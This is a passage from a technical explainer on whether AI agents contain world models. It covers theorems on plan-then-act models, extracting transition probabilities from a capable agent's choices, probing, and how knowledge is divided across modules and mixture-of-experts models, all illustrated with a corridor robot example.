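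OneWM remains separate in interface, because an engineer can supply a sequence of actions and ask for the resulting video, but not in training, because the imitation loss also affects the video component. More faithful video is only limited evidence of separation in content. Testing for that would also require actions that the people in the recordings would never have taken.

### Is a world-action model a stronger controller?

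When OneWM generates actions, its action component can use the frames the robot has already observed but not the predicted ones. The predictions help it only by shaping the network during training. Plan-then-act models use a predicted future to choose the action, which might seem to make them more capable than a policy that maps observations directly to actions.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that it doesn't, at least in principle. Let $h$ be the history available to the robot and $y$ a possible future. A plan-then-act model draws a future with probability $q_F(y \mid h)$, then an action with probability $q_I(a \mid h, y)$. A direct policy can produce the same actions with the same probabilities if it averages over the futures:

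$$\bar\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_y q_F(y \mid h)\, q_I(a \mid h, y)$$

The corridor's erratic policy, which goes right 90% of the time, makes this concrete. A plan-then-act model trained on its runs learns the following for cell 3:

| Predicted next cell | Probability | Chance that the action was "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 3 (the wheels slip) | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 |

The overall probability of going right is 0.72 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.9, the same as under the erratic policy. Because the two controllers give each action the same probability in every situation, they have the same *closed-loop* behaviour, meaning the sequence of actions and observations that results when the robot acts on what it observes.

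Any plan-then-act controller has an equivalent direct policy of this kind if there is no limit on what the direct policy can represent. Yu's second result is that, under further assumptions, both learn the action probabilities in the recordings when trained by imitation. Both must have the same information when they act, learn from the same recordings and be able to represent the correct probabilities. Training must find the exact optimum for unlimited data. The plan-then-act model must also draw from its full range of predicted futures. If it always chose the most likely future in the corridor, it would go right every time instead of 90% of the time.

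Real networks don't meet these conditions, and small differences can accumulate. Yu shows that if the two controllers' action probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, their success rates over $T$ steps can differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^T$. With a difference of 1% per step and 100 steps, this limit is 63 percentage points. A world-action model could therefore do much better than a direct policy in practice without contradicting the theorem. One possible reason is that learning about the future helps a finite network learn from finite data. But better performance wouldn't show that the model chooses actions by comparing their consequences.

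### What comparing actions adds

A planner that uses a world model to compare candidate actions would go right every time in the corridor if the parcel belonged in cell 5, even though the erratic policy in the recordings sometimes went left. Yu proves that with an exact model and exact planning, such an agent improves on the recorded policy enough to match the best one.

The robot can't make this comparison with a forecast that doesn't depend on the candidate action. If the robot considers "left" and "right" equally often, the best such forecast gives cells 2 and 4 a probability of 0.4 each, while the correct forecast for "right" gives cell 4 a probability of 0.8. More data won't fix this, because one forecast has to cover two actions that lead to different places.

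A world-action model contains more than this forecast because it also connects futures with actions. In the corridor table, the probability of arriving in cell 4 after going right is 0.72 × 1 / 0.9 = 0.8, which matches the transition table. An engineer can therefore turn an exact world-action model into an ordinary world model and use it for planning. (Recovering a model from a policy alone is harder.) The division works only for actions that appear in the recordings. If the erratic policy never went left, the calculation for going left would be 0 / 0, which is undefined.

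Recordings that include an action don't always show what the action causes. Suppose an operator presses a button whenever she hears a lift arrive, and the recordings have no sound. The doors open every time she presses the button and stay shut otherwise. The button may open the doors, or they may open by themselves when the lift arrives. Both explanations fit the recordings perfectly, but they imply different outcomes if a robot presses the button at a random moment. Yu calls for interventions, broader exploration or justified causal assumptions in such cases, because a larger model can't extract information that the recordings don't contain.

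Another of Yu's examples quantifies the effect of the missing information. The person in the recordings always chooses an action that earns 0.5. An alternative earns 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. An imitator always earns 0.5, so in the first world it falls short of the best choice by 0.5. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss reduces the worst shortfall to 0.25, and no method that relies only on the recordings can guarantee less. A single trial of the alternative reveals which world the agent is in and removes the shortfall.

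Yu recommends testing a model's forecasts from the same starting point under several specified actions, then checking whether comparing those actions gives better control than the future-then-action method. Researchers could run both tests on OneWM because it accepts specified actions, but the success rates in its table measure only the actions it generates directly.

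## Does a capable agent contain a world model that can be taken out?

Unlike a world-action model, which also holds forecasts, a policy outputs only actions, but its choices can still reveal facts about the world. If a robot that usually walks the corridor starts calling a porter instead, an onlooker can guess that the floor has become slippery. Zhu notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, someone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities.

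### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its rules don't change. The agent always sees the true state and can get from any state to any other. The corridor meets all these conditions.

A goal consists of sub-goals, each specifying states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, whose length is the goal's *depth*, $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If a competent robot goes looking for the engineer, that suggests the repair was unlikely to work.

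The agent takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its *failure rate*, $\delta$, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P_{\text{best}}(\text{success})$$

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.5, this agent has to achieve it at least 30% of the time. The theorem doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training. It doesn't apply to the robot controlled by a piece of tape marked "go right", because the tape ignores the goal.

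### Reading one probability from the robot's choices

Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely a step right from cell 3 is to reach cell 4. The true probability is 0.8. She can't look inside the robot, but she can give it goals, so she tells it to try the step ten times, returning to cell 3 before each attempt. The robot must also take a first action, "left" or "right", before any of the attempts. It meets the goal if it starts with "left" and at most $k$ attempts succeed, or if it starts with "right" and more than $k$ succeed.

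The robot can always get back to cell 3 eventually, and the goal has no deadline, so its chance of winning depends only on the binomial distribution for ten attempts:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Right |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Right |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Left |

As the engineer raises $k$, a perfect robot switches from "right" to "left" at $k = 8$. The algorithm subtracts a half to get 7.5, the midpoint between the thresholds on either side of the switch, and divides by the 10 attempts to get an estimate of 0.75. With 50 attempts, the robot switches at $k = 40$ and the estimate is 0.79.

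The engineer needs only the robot's first action, so the robot never has to make the attempts. She can repeat the procedure for every combination of cell, action and next cell, of which the corridor has 50. She doesn't have to try every value of $k$, because she can start in the middle and halve the range each time.

A less competent robot gives a less precise estimate. If $\delta$ is 0.5, it may choose a side whose chance of winning is only half the other's. It must then choose "right" at $k = 7$ and "left" at $k = 9$, but at $k = 8$ it may choose either, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. The switch therefore comes at 8 or 9, and the estimate is 0.75 or 0.85.

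### How accurate is the recovered model?

Let $N$ be the number of attempts, $p$ the true probability and $X$ the number of successes. If the switch comes at $k^*$, the robot chose "more than $k^* - 1$" just before it. Its failure rate allows this only if

$$P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a random quantity exceeds its mean by $t$ or more standard deviations with probability at most $1/(1+t^2)$. Together these imply that $t^2 \le 1/(1-\delta)$, so $k^*$ can't be far above the mean, and by the same reasoning it can't be far below. For a perfect agent, the switch comes within one standard deviation of the mean number of successes.

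Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the outcome, and the first action uses one more. That makes $n = 2N + 1$. In terms of depth, the bound that Richens and colleagues prove is

$$\left|\hat p - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate. For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 101$, which means 50 attempts, the error is at most 0.07 if $\delta = 0$ and at most 0.10 if $\delta = 0.5$.

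Depth can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate, but does so for every goal up to depth 5,001, the bound for $p = 0.5$ is still 0.1. So even an agent that fails at most very long tasks must have learned a lot about its environment if it reliably achieves a small fraction of the best possible success rate.

The algorithm can miss rare events. If a step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a wheel, a perfect robot that has to bet on the outcome of 50 attempts will bet on no breakages, and the algorithm will estimate the probability as zero. The absolute error is tiny, but the recovered model leaves out the breakage entirely. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

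The algorithm recovers the real probabilities, which may differ from the ones the agent uses. A robot that wrongly put the chance of success at 0.5 would switch at $k = 5$, and the algorithm would return 0.45. But at $k = 5$ the robot would be betting on an outcome with probability 0.03 instead of one with probability 0.97, so it wouldn't meet the competence condition unless $\delta$ was close to 1. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is instead competent according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model with the same error bound.

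### Agents that don't need a model

A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, which only have to bring about some condition at the next step. We can't learn anything about the size of any transition probability from the choices of a myopic agent, even a perfect one. If the corridor robot is in cell 3 and has to be in cell 4 after one step, it should step right whether the chance of success is 0.8 or 0.01.

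The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effect. Any set of choices is then optimal, and the transition probability the actions share could be anything from 0 to 1. No procedure can rule this world out from the agent's choices alone.

A long horizon isn't enough either if the agent has only one goal. If a deterministic policy for delivering parcels to cell 5 depends only on the robot's cell, it consists of five choices between left and right. Those choices convey at most five bits, which isn't enough to determine ten rows of probabilities. The theorem needs both longer tasks and many different goals. Brooks's toy cars had a few fixed behaviours and didn't accept new goals, so the theorem gives no reason to think they contained a world model. The theorem does count against extending his view to an agent that can do almost anything it is asked.

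Richens and colleagues therefore argue that there is no model-free path to a general agent. This removes one reason to avoid model-based designs, since learning the dynamics implicitly doesn't spare an agent the work of learning them. But a single network can meet the theorem's conditions, so the result isn't an argument for a separate module.

### Isn't this the good regulator theorem?

The idea that control requires a model goes back at least to 1970, when the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*. It is usually summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, such as a thermostat.

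The theorem is much weaker than its summary. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model, with the action for each state representing that state. But a deterministic policy can use the same action in every state. The tape marked "go right" is deterministic and reliably brings the robot to cell 5, so by this standard it would be a model of the corridor, even though nobody could use it to predict where a step left would end.

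*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this weakness with the result about myopic agents. Constant policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires coordination over many steps. The newer theorem avoids the problem by testing for transition probabilities, which a constant policy can't supply.

*Representation theorems*, a related family of results, show that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it had beliefs and maximised expected utility. An agent may behave this way even if it has learned nothing. Richens and colleagues point out that someone could assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts entirely at random.

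### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random behaviour 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length.

They used a simpler version of the bet. The agent chooses between a run of $n$ successes and a run of $m$ failures, and the engineer looks for the $m$ at which its choice switches. In the corridor, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.107. One failure has a probability of 0.2 and two in a row have a probability of 0.04, so the agent switches at $m = 2$. The algorithm again subtracts a half from $m$ and solves $p^{10} = (1-p)^{1.5}$, which gives a $p$ of about 0.79.

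These are the average errors in the recovered transition probabilities:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Agents with more experience yielded better models. Deeper goals also helped at first, but the errors hardly fell beyond a depth of about 50. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own mistakes about the environment, which questioning could not correct.

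Every agent failed completely on at least some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The extraction still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for real systems, which are bound to fail completely at some goals.

However, these agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit table of transition probabilities and used it to calculate its choices. The algorithm had no access to the table, so the experiment shows that choices alone are enough to reconstruct it, but not that an agent trained without a model develops one. Richens and colleagues suggest applying the algorithm to existing agents that learn to follow goals in the same formal language, which would be a more direct test.

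### When the agent acts at random

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents, but many learned policies choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such policies if $\delta$ is below 0.5.

The failure rate has to be below 0.5 because a robot can achieve 0.5 without any information about the floor. A robot that chooses its side of the bet by tossing a fair coin, then carries out its attempts perfectly, wins half the time whatever the value of $k$. The best possible robot wins at most 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most 0.5. A robot with a failure rate below 0.5 has to favour the better side whenever the two chances are far enough apart, so the engineer can look for the point where the favoured side changes.

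Cifuentes's guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's guarantee for deterministic agents. With 50 attempts and a true probability of 0.5, Cifuentes's bound is 0.11 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for an agent with $\delta = 0.4$, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 in the original theorem.

Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't need to be quite so general. Written as a formal goal, the bet on at most $k$ successes lists every acceptable order of successes and failures, and there are about 10 billion ways to get exactly 40 successes in 50 attempts. Goals with only two alternatives, like the runs of successes and failures in the experiment, are enough to recover the probabilities. With these goals, the error for deterministic agents with $\delta$ below 0.5 shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, which for large $n$ is faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original bound.

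Nayebi drops the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal and assumes only a low average shortfall, $\bar\delta$, across the bets. Instead of looking for a switch, Nayebi's method adds up the probabilities with which the agent chooses "more than $k$", for every $k$. For a perfect corridor robot with ten attempts, the result is again 0.75. One version of the bound on the average error is roughly

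$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt{N}} + 1.5\,\bar\delta$$

With 10,000 attempts and an average shortfall of 2%, this comes to about 0.05. More attempts shrink the first term but not the second, because an agent with a good average can still have no information about a few transitions, and longer bets on the other transitions won't reveal those gaps.

### When the agent can't see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent's observations don't determine the state. The 2026 papers give answers that seem to conflict.

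Cifuentes proves that the probabilities can still be recovered even if every state looks the same, because the goals in the proof still refer to the true states. A robot that can't tell the cells apart can wander at random until it has stepped right from cell 3 ten times, and it may win its bet without knowing it. Only its first action requires knowledge, and to choose it well, the robot has to know the chance of success. Cifuentes notes that wandering works only because the goal has no deadline, so the result might fail if robots were penalised for being slow.

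Recovering the world model can fail if the goals refer to what the robot observes. When every cell looks the same, no goal about the camera image depends on which cell the robot is in, so the robot can pursue these goals perfectly without knowing anything about the floor. In the corridor with red end walls, an engineer could still recover some information. When the robot tries to step right from cell 1, the red wall disappears from view exactly when the step succeeds, so bets about the image would reveal the probability that it succeeds. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an engineer can recover in general from goals about observations.

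Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion. Different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal of limited depth, so good performance doesn't guarantee that the hidden transition probabilities can be recovered. The agent does need a memory that distinguishes between histories with different futures. In the corridor, it must remember how many steps it has taken since it last saw a red wall.

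Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the engineer can restart the environment and return the agent to the same history to query it again. They find that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model of how its observations change. Recreating the agent's situation approximately is enough, and it needs far fewer samples while adding only a small error. But the model predicts what the agent will see, which may not determine the hidden state of the environment.

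A robot may also see its position clearly but not know which of several environments it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and an agent does well in both, its memory in that state must differ between the two environments.

A robot has carried a few parcels along the corridor and is back in cell 1. As before, it should walk on the dry floor and summon the porter on the polished one, and the wrong choice loses at least 1 compared with the right one. If the robot's average loss compared with the best policy is at most 0.1 on each floor, it always reaches this decision, and later rewards count almost fully, the theorem implies that its memories on the two floors differ by at least 0.8 in *total variation*. This means that some yes-or-no test of the memory gives "yes" at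 least 80 percentage points more often on one floor than on the other.

If there is no porter, the robot should walk on either floor, so it doesn't have to remember which one it is on. If there is a porter, a single bit that records "slippery" is enough, and the robot doesn't have to store the numbers 0.8 and 0.5. To recover those numbers, Yamin and colleagues need a further set of goals whose values depend on the next state, and a memory that contains enough to estimate those values.

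### What no set of goals reveals

Even if the agent is perfect and can observe everything, some facts about the environment can't be recovered. Suppose the corridor robot tries to step right and slips. It would also have slipped stepping left if a wet patch makes the wheels spin in both directions, but probably not if each direction has its own faulty gear. Both cases have the same transition table and the same best choices for every goal, so Nayebi concludes that such *counterfactuals* can't be recovered without further assumptions.

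Cause and effect within a single moment can also be hidden. Suppose a warning light and a siren always come on together. Either could trigger the other, and an agent that only has to achieve goals in this building doesn't need to know which, unless someone may later disconnect the siren. Richens and Everitt showed in earlier work that agents that adapt to a wide enough range of changes in their environment must have learned a causal model. Combining the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A recovered transition table could therefore pass the content test for any goal and still not predict what happens after the wiring changes.

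### Looking inside instead

Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can also train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some fact about the world from that activity. In the best-known example, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves, although it never saw a board. A probe could identify the contents of each square with an error of about 2%, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity so that a piece appeared to change colour, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

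Probing and questioning have different limitations. A probe needs access to the network and, usually, someone to decide in advance which facts to look for. A powerful probe might also compute the board state on its own, making it unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. The questioning algorithm needs only the agent's choices, and it recovers how the state changes, whereas the Othello probe recovers only the present state. But questioning can miss knowledge that the agent fails to use. A robot with a perfect transition table and a badly broken planner would give useless answers to the bets, though a probe might still find the table.

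Neither method shows that a network will use the right rules when it learns something new. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues published a test for this, the *inductive bias probe*. They train an already trained network further on many small artificial datasets in which the correct answer depends only on the true state. If the network's knowledge is organised around that state, the network should give the same answers for two histories that lead to the same state and be able to give different answers when the states differ.

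They applied this idea to a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. A search for the formula that best described those answers found a different, physically meaningless law for each sample of solar systems. In Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. That is enough to predict the next legal move, just as a rough idea of Manhattan's streets was enough to give directions until some of the streets closed.

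These networks don't contradict the theorem, because they had learned to predict sequences and nobody had shown that they could achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps. But they do show that good performance at one task is weak evidence of a model that would work for another.

### Information without a module

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that the agent "contains" a world model in the unusual sense that its policy determines the transition probabilities to within the stated error. They say this doesn't show how the agent uses that information, for example whether it uses it to plan.

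A robot could hold a printed list of answers to the bets about cell 3, along with fixed instructions for getting back to that cell. For ten attempts, the list reads "right" for $k$ from 0 to 7 and "left" from 8 upwards. The robot answers every bet on the list perfectly, and the engineer can read off 0.75 as before, yet nothing in the robot computes where a step will lead. If she asks about 11 attempts, it has no answer. A real network couldn't store a separate answer for every goal, so it presumably relies on something more compact, but the theorem doesn't show what that is or whether it is in one place.

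To show that an agent plans, researchers have to look at how it computes its choices. In a 2025 study, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without an explicit model. They found internal activity that represented where it would later push the boxes, and when they altered this activity, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. This is evidence that the agent forms and uses plans, but not that it has a separate module for planning, since the same network produces the plan and the action.

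The engineer can take a copy of the information out of a capable agent. The agent may fail the interface test, but a series of bets provides a slow substitute. The same parameters may have learned both the dynamics and the choices, so the two may not have been separate in training. The copy is an ordinary transition table. She can inspect it, correct it and give it to a different planner with a different goal, and within the error bound it will work as well for that planner as a table learned from scratch. Correcting the copy won't improve the original agent, because the agent doesn't use it.

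The copying also takes a lot of work. The experiment's 20 states and 5 actions give 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and an environment with 10,000 states and 5 actions would give 500 million. A robot that works from camera images has no ready-made list of states, so someone would have to decide what counts as a state before the copying could begin.

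## How far do specialised agents and modules divide knowledge between them?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents that are competent at every goal up to some depth, but most working agents are specialists. A courier robot and a cleaning robot in the same building can each do their job well while knowing little about the other's.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that falls short of the optimum cannot be competent at every goal. Their proof covers deterministic policies that depend only on the present state and the goal. Whatever failure rate is permitted, such an agent will exceed it on some sufficiently long goal, because small shortfalls multiply. If a robot gets through a door 99% as often as the best possible robot, it has less than 1% of that robot's chance of getting through 500 times in a row. Lu and colleagues therefore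 examine what an agent's choices reveal about each transition separately.

### One building, two robots

Suppose each robot has learned from its own rounds and uses 0.5 for anything it has never tried:

| Event | True probability | Courier's estimate | Cleaner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lift arrives within a minute | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The fire door opens at the first push | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
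| A wet floor dries in ten minutes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The roof hatch opens at the first pull | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Their knowledge overlaps at the fire door, which both of them use, and neither has any information about the roof hatch.

An engineer can check these estimates with bets like those in the extraction algorithm. The robot has to push the fire door ten times, and its first action commits it to either exactly $r$ openings or exactly $r+1$. If the door opens with probability 0.8, eight openings (0.30) are more likely than seven (0.20) or nine (0.27). A well-informed robot therefore bets on the higher number until $r$ reaches 8, then switches to the lower one. A switch at 8 implies a probability between 8/11 and 9/11 (0.73 and 0.82), and the algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.77.

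The true value lies inside this range, so the transition gets a certificate. When the cleaner bets on the lift, it switches at $r = 5$, which implies a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. This is far from 0.9, so the lift transition gets no certificate.

For a certified transition with true probability $p$ and estimate $\hat p$, Lu and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-2\delta} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

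Here $n$ is the number of attempts and $\delta$, which must be below 0.5, is the failure rate on these bets alone. For a perfect robot, the error after ten attempts is at most 0.045. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound for the fire door after 100 attempts is about 0.026, and most of that comes from the second term, which more attempts don't reduce. In one of their comparisons at depth 100, the new bound is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the bound of Richens and colleagues.

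However, the engineer needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether to issue the certificate. The engineer can therefore use the method to audit where a robot's choices fit the facts, but not to discover new facts.

Doing well on these bets also requires more than being a good courier. Like the corridor robot and the porter, the courier needs to estimate the lift's reliability only if it has an alternative, such as the stairs, and even then a rough estimate may be enough. A specialist must know the transitions its goals depend on accurately enough to choose well between its options.

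A transition can fail the audit because the agent's estimate is wrong or because the agent plans poorly with a correct estimate. Either could explain the cleaner's bad bets on the lift. Lu and colleagues prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which. For any set of goals on which an agent does badly, they can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour counts as competent. Suppose the agent's failure rate exceeds 0.5 on ten-step goals that the best agent achieves 90% of the time, and the permitted failure rate is 0.1. The false model must then differ from the real world by more than 0.019 in at least one transition. Because that difference is small, the theorem shows that the agent's model is undetermined, but not that it is badly wrong.

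They tested the audit on ten agents that each learned from 4,000 random steps in a world of 20 states. Errors on certified transitions fell as the bets became longer, while errors on uncertified transitions stayed high. In a maze of 625 states, agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at certified transitions. When they had to fetch a pen and write on paper, both at uncertified transitions, they behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. These agents planned with explicit tables of probabilities, so the experiments show the effect of gaps in a table but not how a neural network divides its knowledge.

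An engineer could combine the courier's entry for the lift with the cleaner's entry for the floor if both robots describe the building the same way. The fire door is in both tables, so if someone repairs it, both entries need changing.

### Does a network learn the same rule twice?

A single network that does both jobs could store its knowledge of the fire door once and use it for either. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether ordinary networks share knowledge in this way. They trained a network, froze its weights and then learned a *mask*, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. They trained the mask so that the network performed well on one chosen function, with a penalty for every weight kept. The weights the mask keeps are the module for that function.

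In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, $a+b$ and $c+d$, and give the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. The networks learned a separate adder for each pair, although one would have been enough for both. With only the weights in the first pair's mask, accuracy was 100% on the first pair and 1% on the second, no better than guessing. When the researchers removed only those weights, accuracy on the second pair was still 94% in a feedforward network and 100% in a recurrent one, while accuracy on the first pair dropped to 20% and 2%, respectively.

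They also trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Sharing seemed to depend more on whether the operations had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they did the same calculation.

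Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must both move information and transform it. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, the network would have to bring each pair to it in the same format and send each answer to the right place. If larger networks have the same difficulty, a network that has learned about the fire door through two tasks may hold two copies of the rule, and correcting one copy could leave the other wrong.

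Designers can instead build separate modules and let training determine which module does what. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested this approach with about 20,000 models. Each task had 2 to 32 rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers, and every example included a label for the rule that applied. The modular systems had one module for each rule.

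Modules that received the correct assignment from the start usually did best. When the system had to learn the assignment, it beat a single undivided network only by a small margin, and with few rules the undivided network was often just as good. The learned systems fell short partly because of *collapse*, in which some modules do little work while others cover several rules. Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case as

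$$C = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where $R$ is the number of modules and $p(m)$ is module $m$'s share of the work. With four modules, an equal division gives $C = 0$. If the least used module does 10% of the work, $C$ is 0.6, and if it does none, $C$ is 1. Collapse became worse as the number of rules increased. Restricting the routing decision to the rule label helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

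These were small networks on artificial tasks, but they show why a diagram with separate boxes isn't evidence that the boxes contain separate knowledge.

### What experts in language models do

Many large language models now have modules of this kind. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The layer's output is

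$$y = \sum_i g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight, which is zero for every expert that the router leaves out. The name suggests one expert for biology and another for law, but the main purpose of the design is to save computation.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) find narrower specialists. For each of several hundred experts, they collected the 20 passages in which it had the most influence and asked a language model to describe in a sentence what the expert does. The language model then used the description to tell new passages in which the expert was active from ones in which other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another completes chemical names with endings such as "-amine",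 and a third handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

Herbst and colleagues then wrote test sentences for 30 experts in a model called OLMoE. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the intended expert should become active at "the" and promote "room". The intended expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the target word, but this criterion is easy to meet because the model activates only eight experts in a layer at a time. The controls are more convincing, because the router didn't select the expert in 80% of sentences written for other experts. The test measures an expert's contribution without removing the expert, so it can't show whether the others would have compensated.

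Different subjects draw on partly different neurons, but these are spread across experts rather than concentrated in one. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored every neuron in the experts of six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output. They compared the top 6.25% of neurons for mathematics, medicine, code, chat and Chinese text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

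Between 13% and 23% of experts held more than their expected share of a domain's exclusive neurons, and together they held 66–83% of those neurons. These experts also served other domains. Only 28–40% of a domain's top neurons were exclusive to it. Some overlap is unsurprising because Zhou and colleagues treated open questions and multiple-choice questions on the same subject as separate groups.

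None of this separates a world model from a policy, because the divisions are by subject rather than between prediction and action. For example, the neurons that matter for medical text may help a model both predict how an illness will progress and write a prescription.

### Confining knowledge during training

Developers can also push knowledge into particular experts while the model trains. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) use document boundaries to do this, assuming that a document usually stays on one subject. The router averages its scores for each expert over the whole document and picks a pool of experts. It then sends every token in the document to experts from that pool. In an article about kidneys, even the word "the" goes to an expert in the article's pool. The pool size varies at random so that the model doesn't depend on one size.

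EMO has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens alongside a standard model with the same architecture. They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and measured the drop in test scores:

| Experts kept | Drop in EMO | Drop in the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

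The full EMO model scored about the same as the standard model on general knowledge (42.8 against 42.4) and slightly lower on school mathematics (12.0 against 13.9). Groups of tokens that used similar experts corresponded to subjects such as health or US elections in EMO, but to prepositions or definite articles in the standard model.

The table shows that a small group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but not that the group is necessary, because the discarded experts might also hold knowledge of it. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups to block risky biomedical knowledge, but that would work only if no other part of the model held the same knowledge. EMO's experts don't have to hold all the grammar and common facts they need, because one expert is always active and all subjects share the attention layers.

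They also trained a group of 32 experts further on its own, then put it back in the model in place of the originals. The full model improved, but less than the group did by itself. An improvement inside a module therefore doesn't fully carry over to the full model when the router can also send tokens to other experts.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) confines knowledge more strictly, by controlling which weights can change during training on each data set. It starts with a model trained on public text. Each data owner copies the model's feedforward networks to make a new expert, then trains that expert on private data while the original networks and the attention layers stay frozen. Because every expert learns to work beside the same frozen model, developers can later combine the experts without pooling the data.

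Each expert also comes with its own *router embedding*, a list of numbers that the router compares with each token. The expert's owner trains this embedding against the public expert's. The combined model's router is a stack of these embeddings. Because private experts are never trained against each other, Shi and colleagues add a negative bias to each one, so that the router chooses it over the public expert only when its match is clearly better.

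They tested the method with seven data sets that stood in for private ones, including news, code and academic papers. The combined model improved on the public model by an average of 41% in relative terms across 31 tasks, and beat earlier ways of merging models by 10.1%. Removing an expert and its embedding removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, because the data never changed any other weights.

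The guarantee covers data rather than the facts in it. If a news archive and the public text both report an election result, deleting the news expert leaves the result in the public model. To remove the fact, developers would have to find every data set that contains it. The guarantee also doesn't make an expert independent, since a news expert can't process a sentence without the public model's attention layers.

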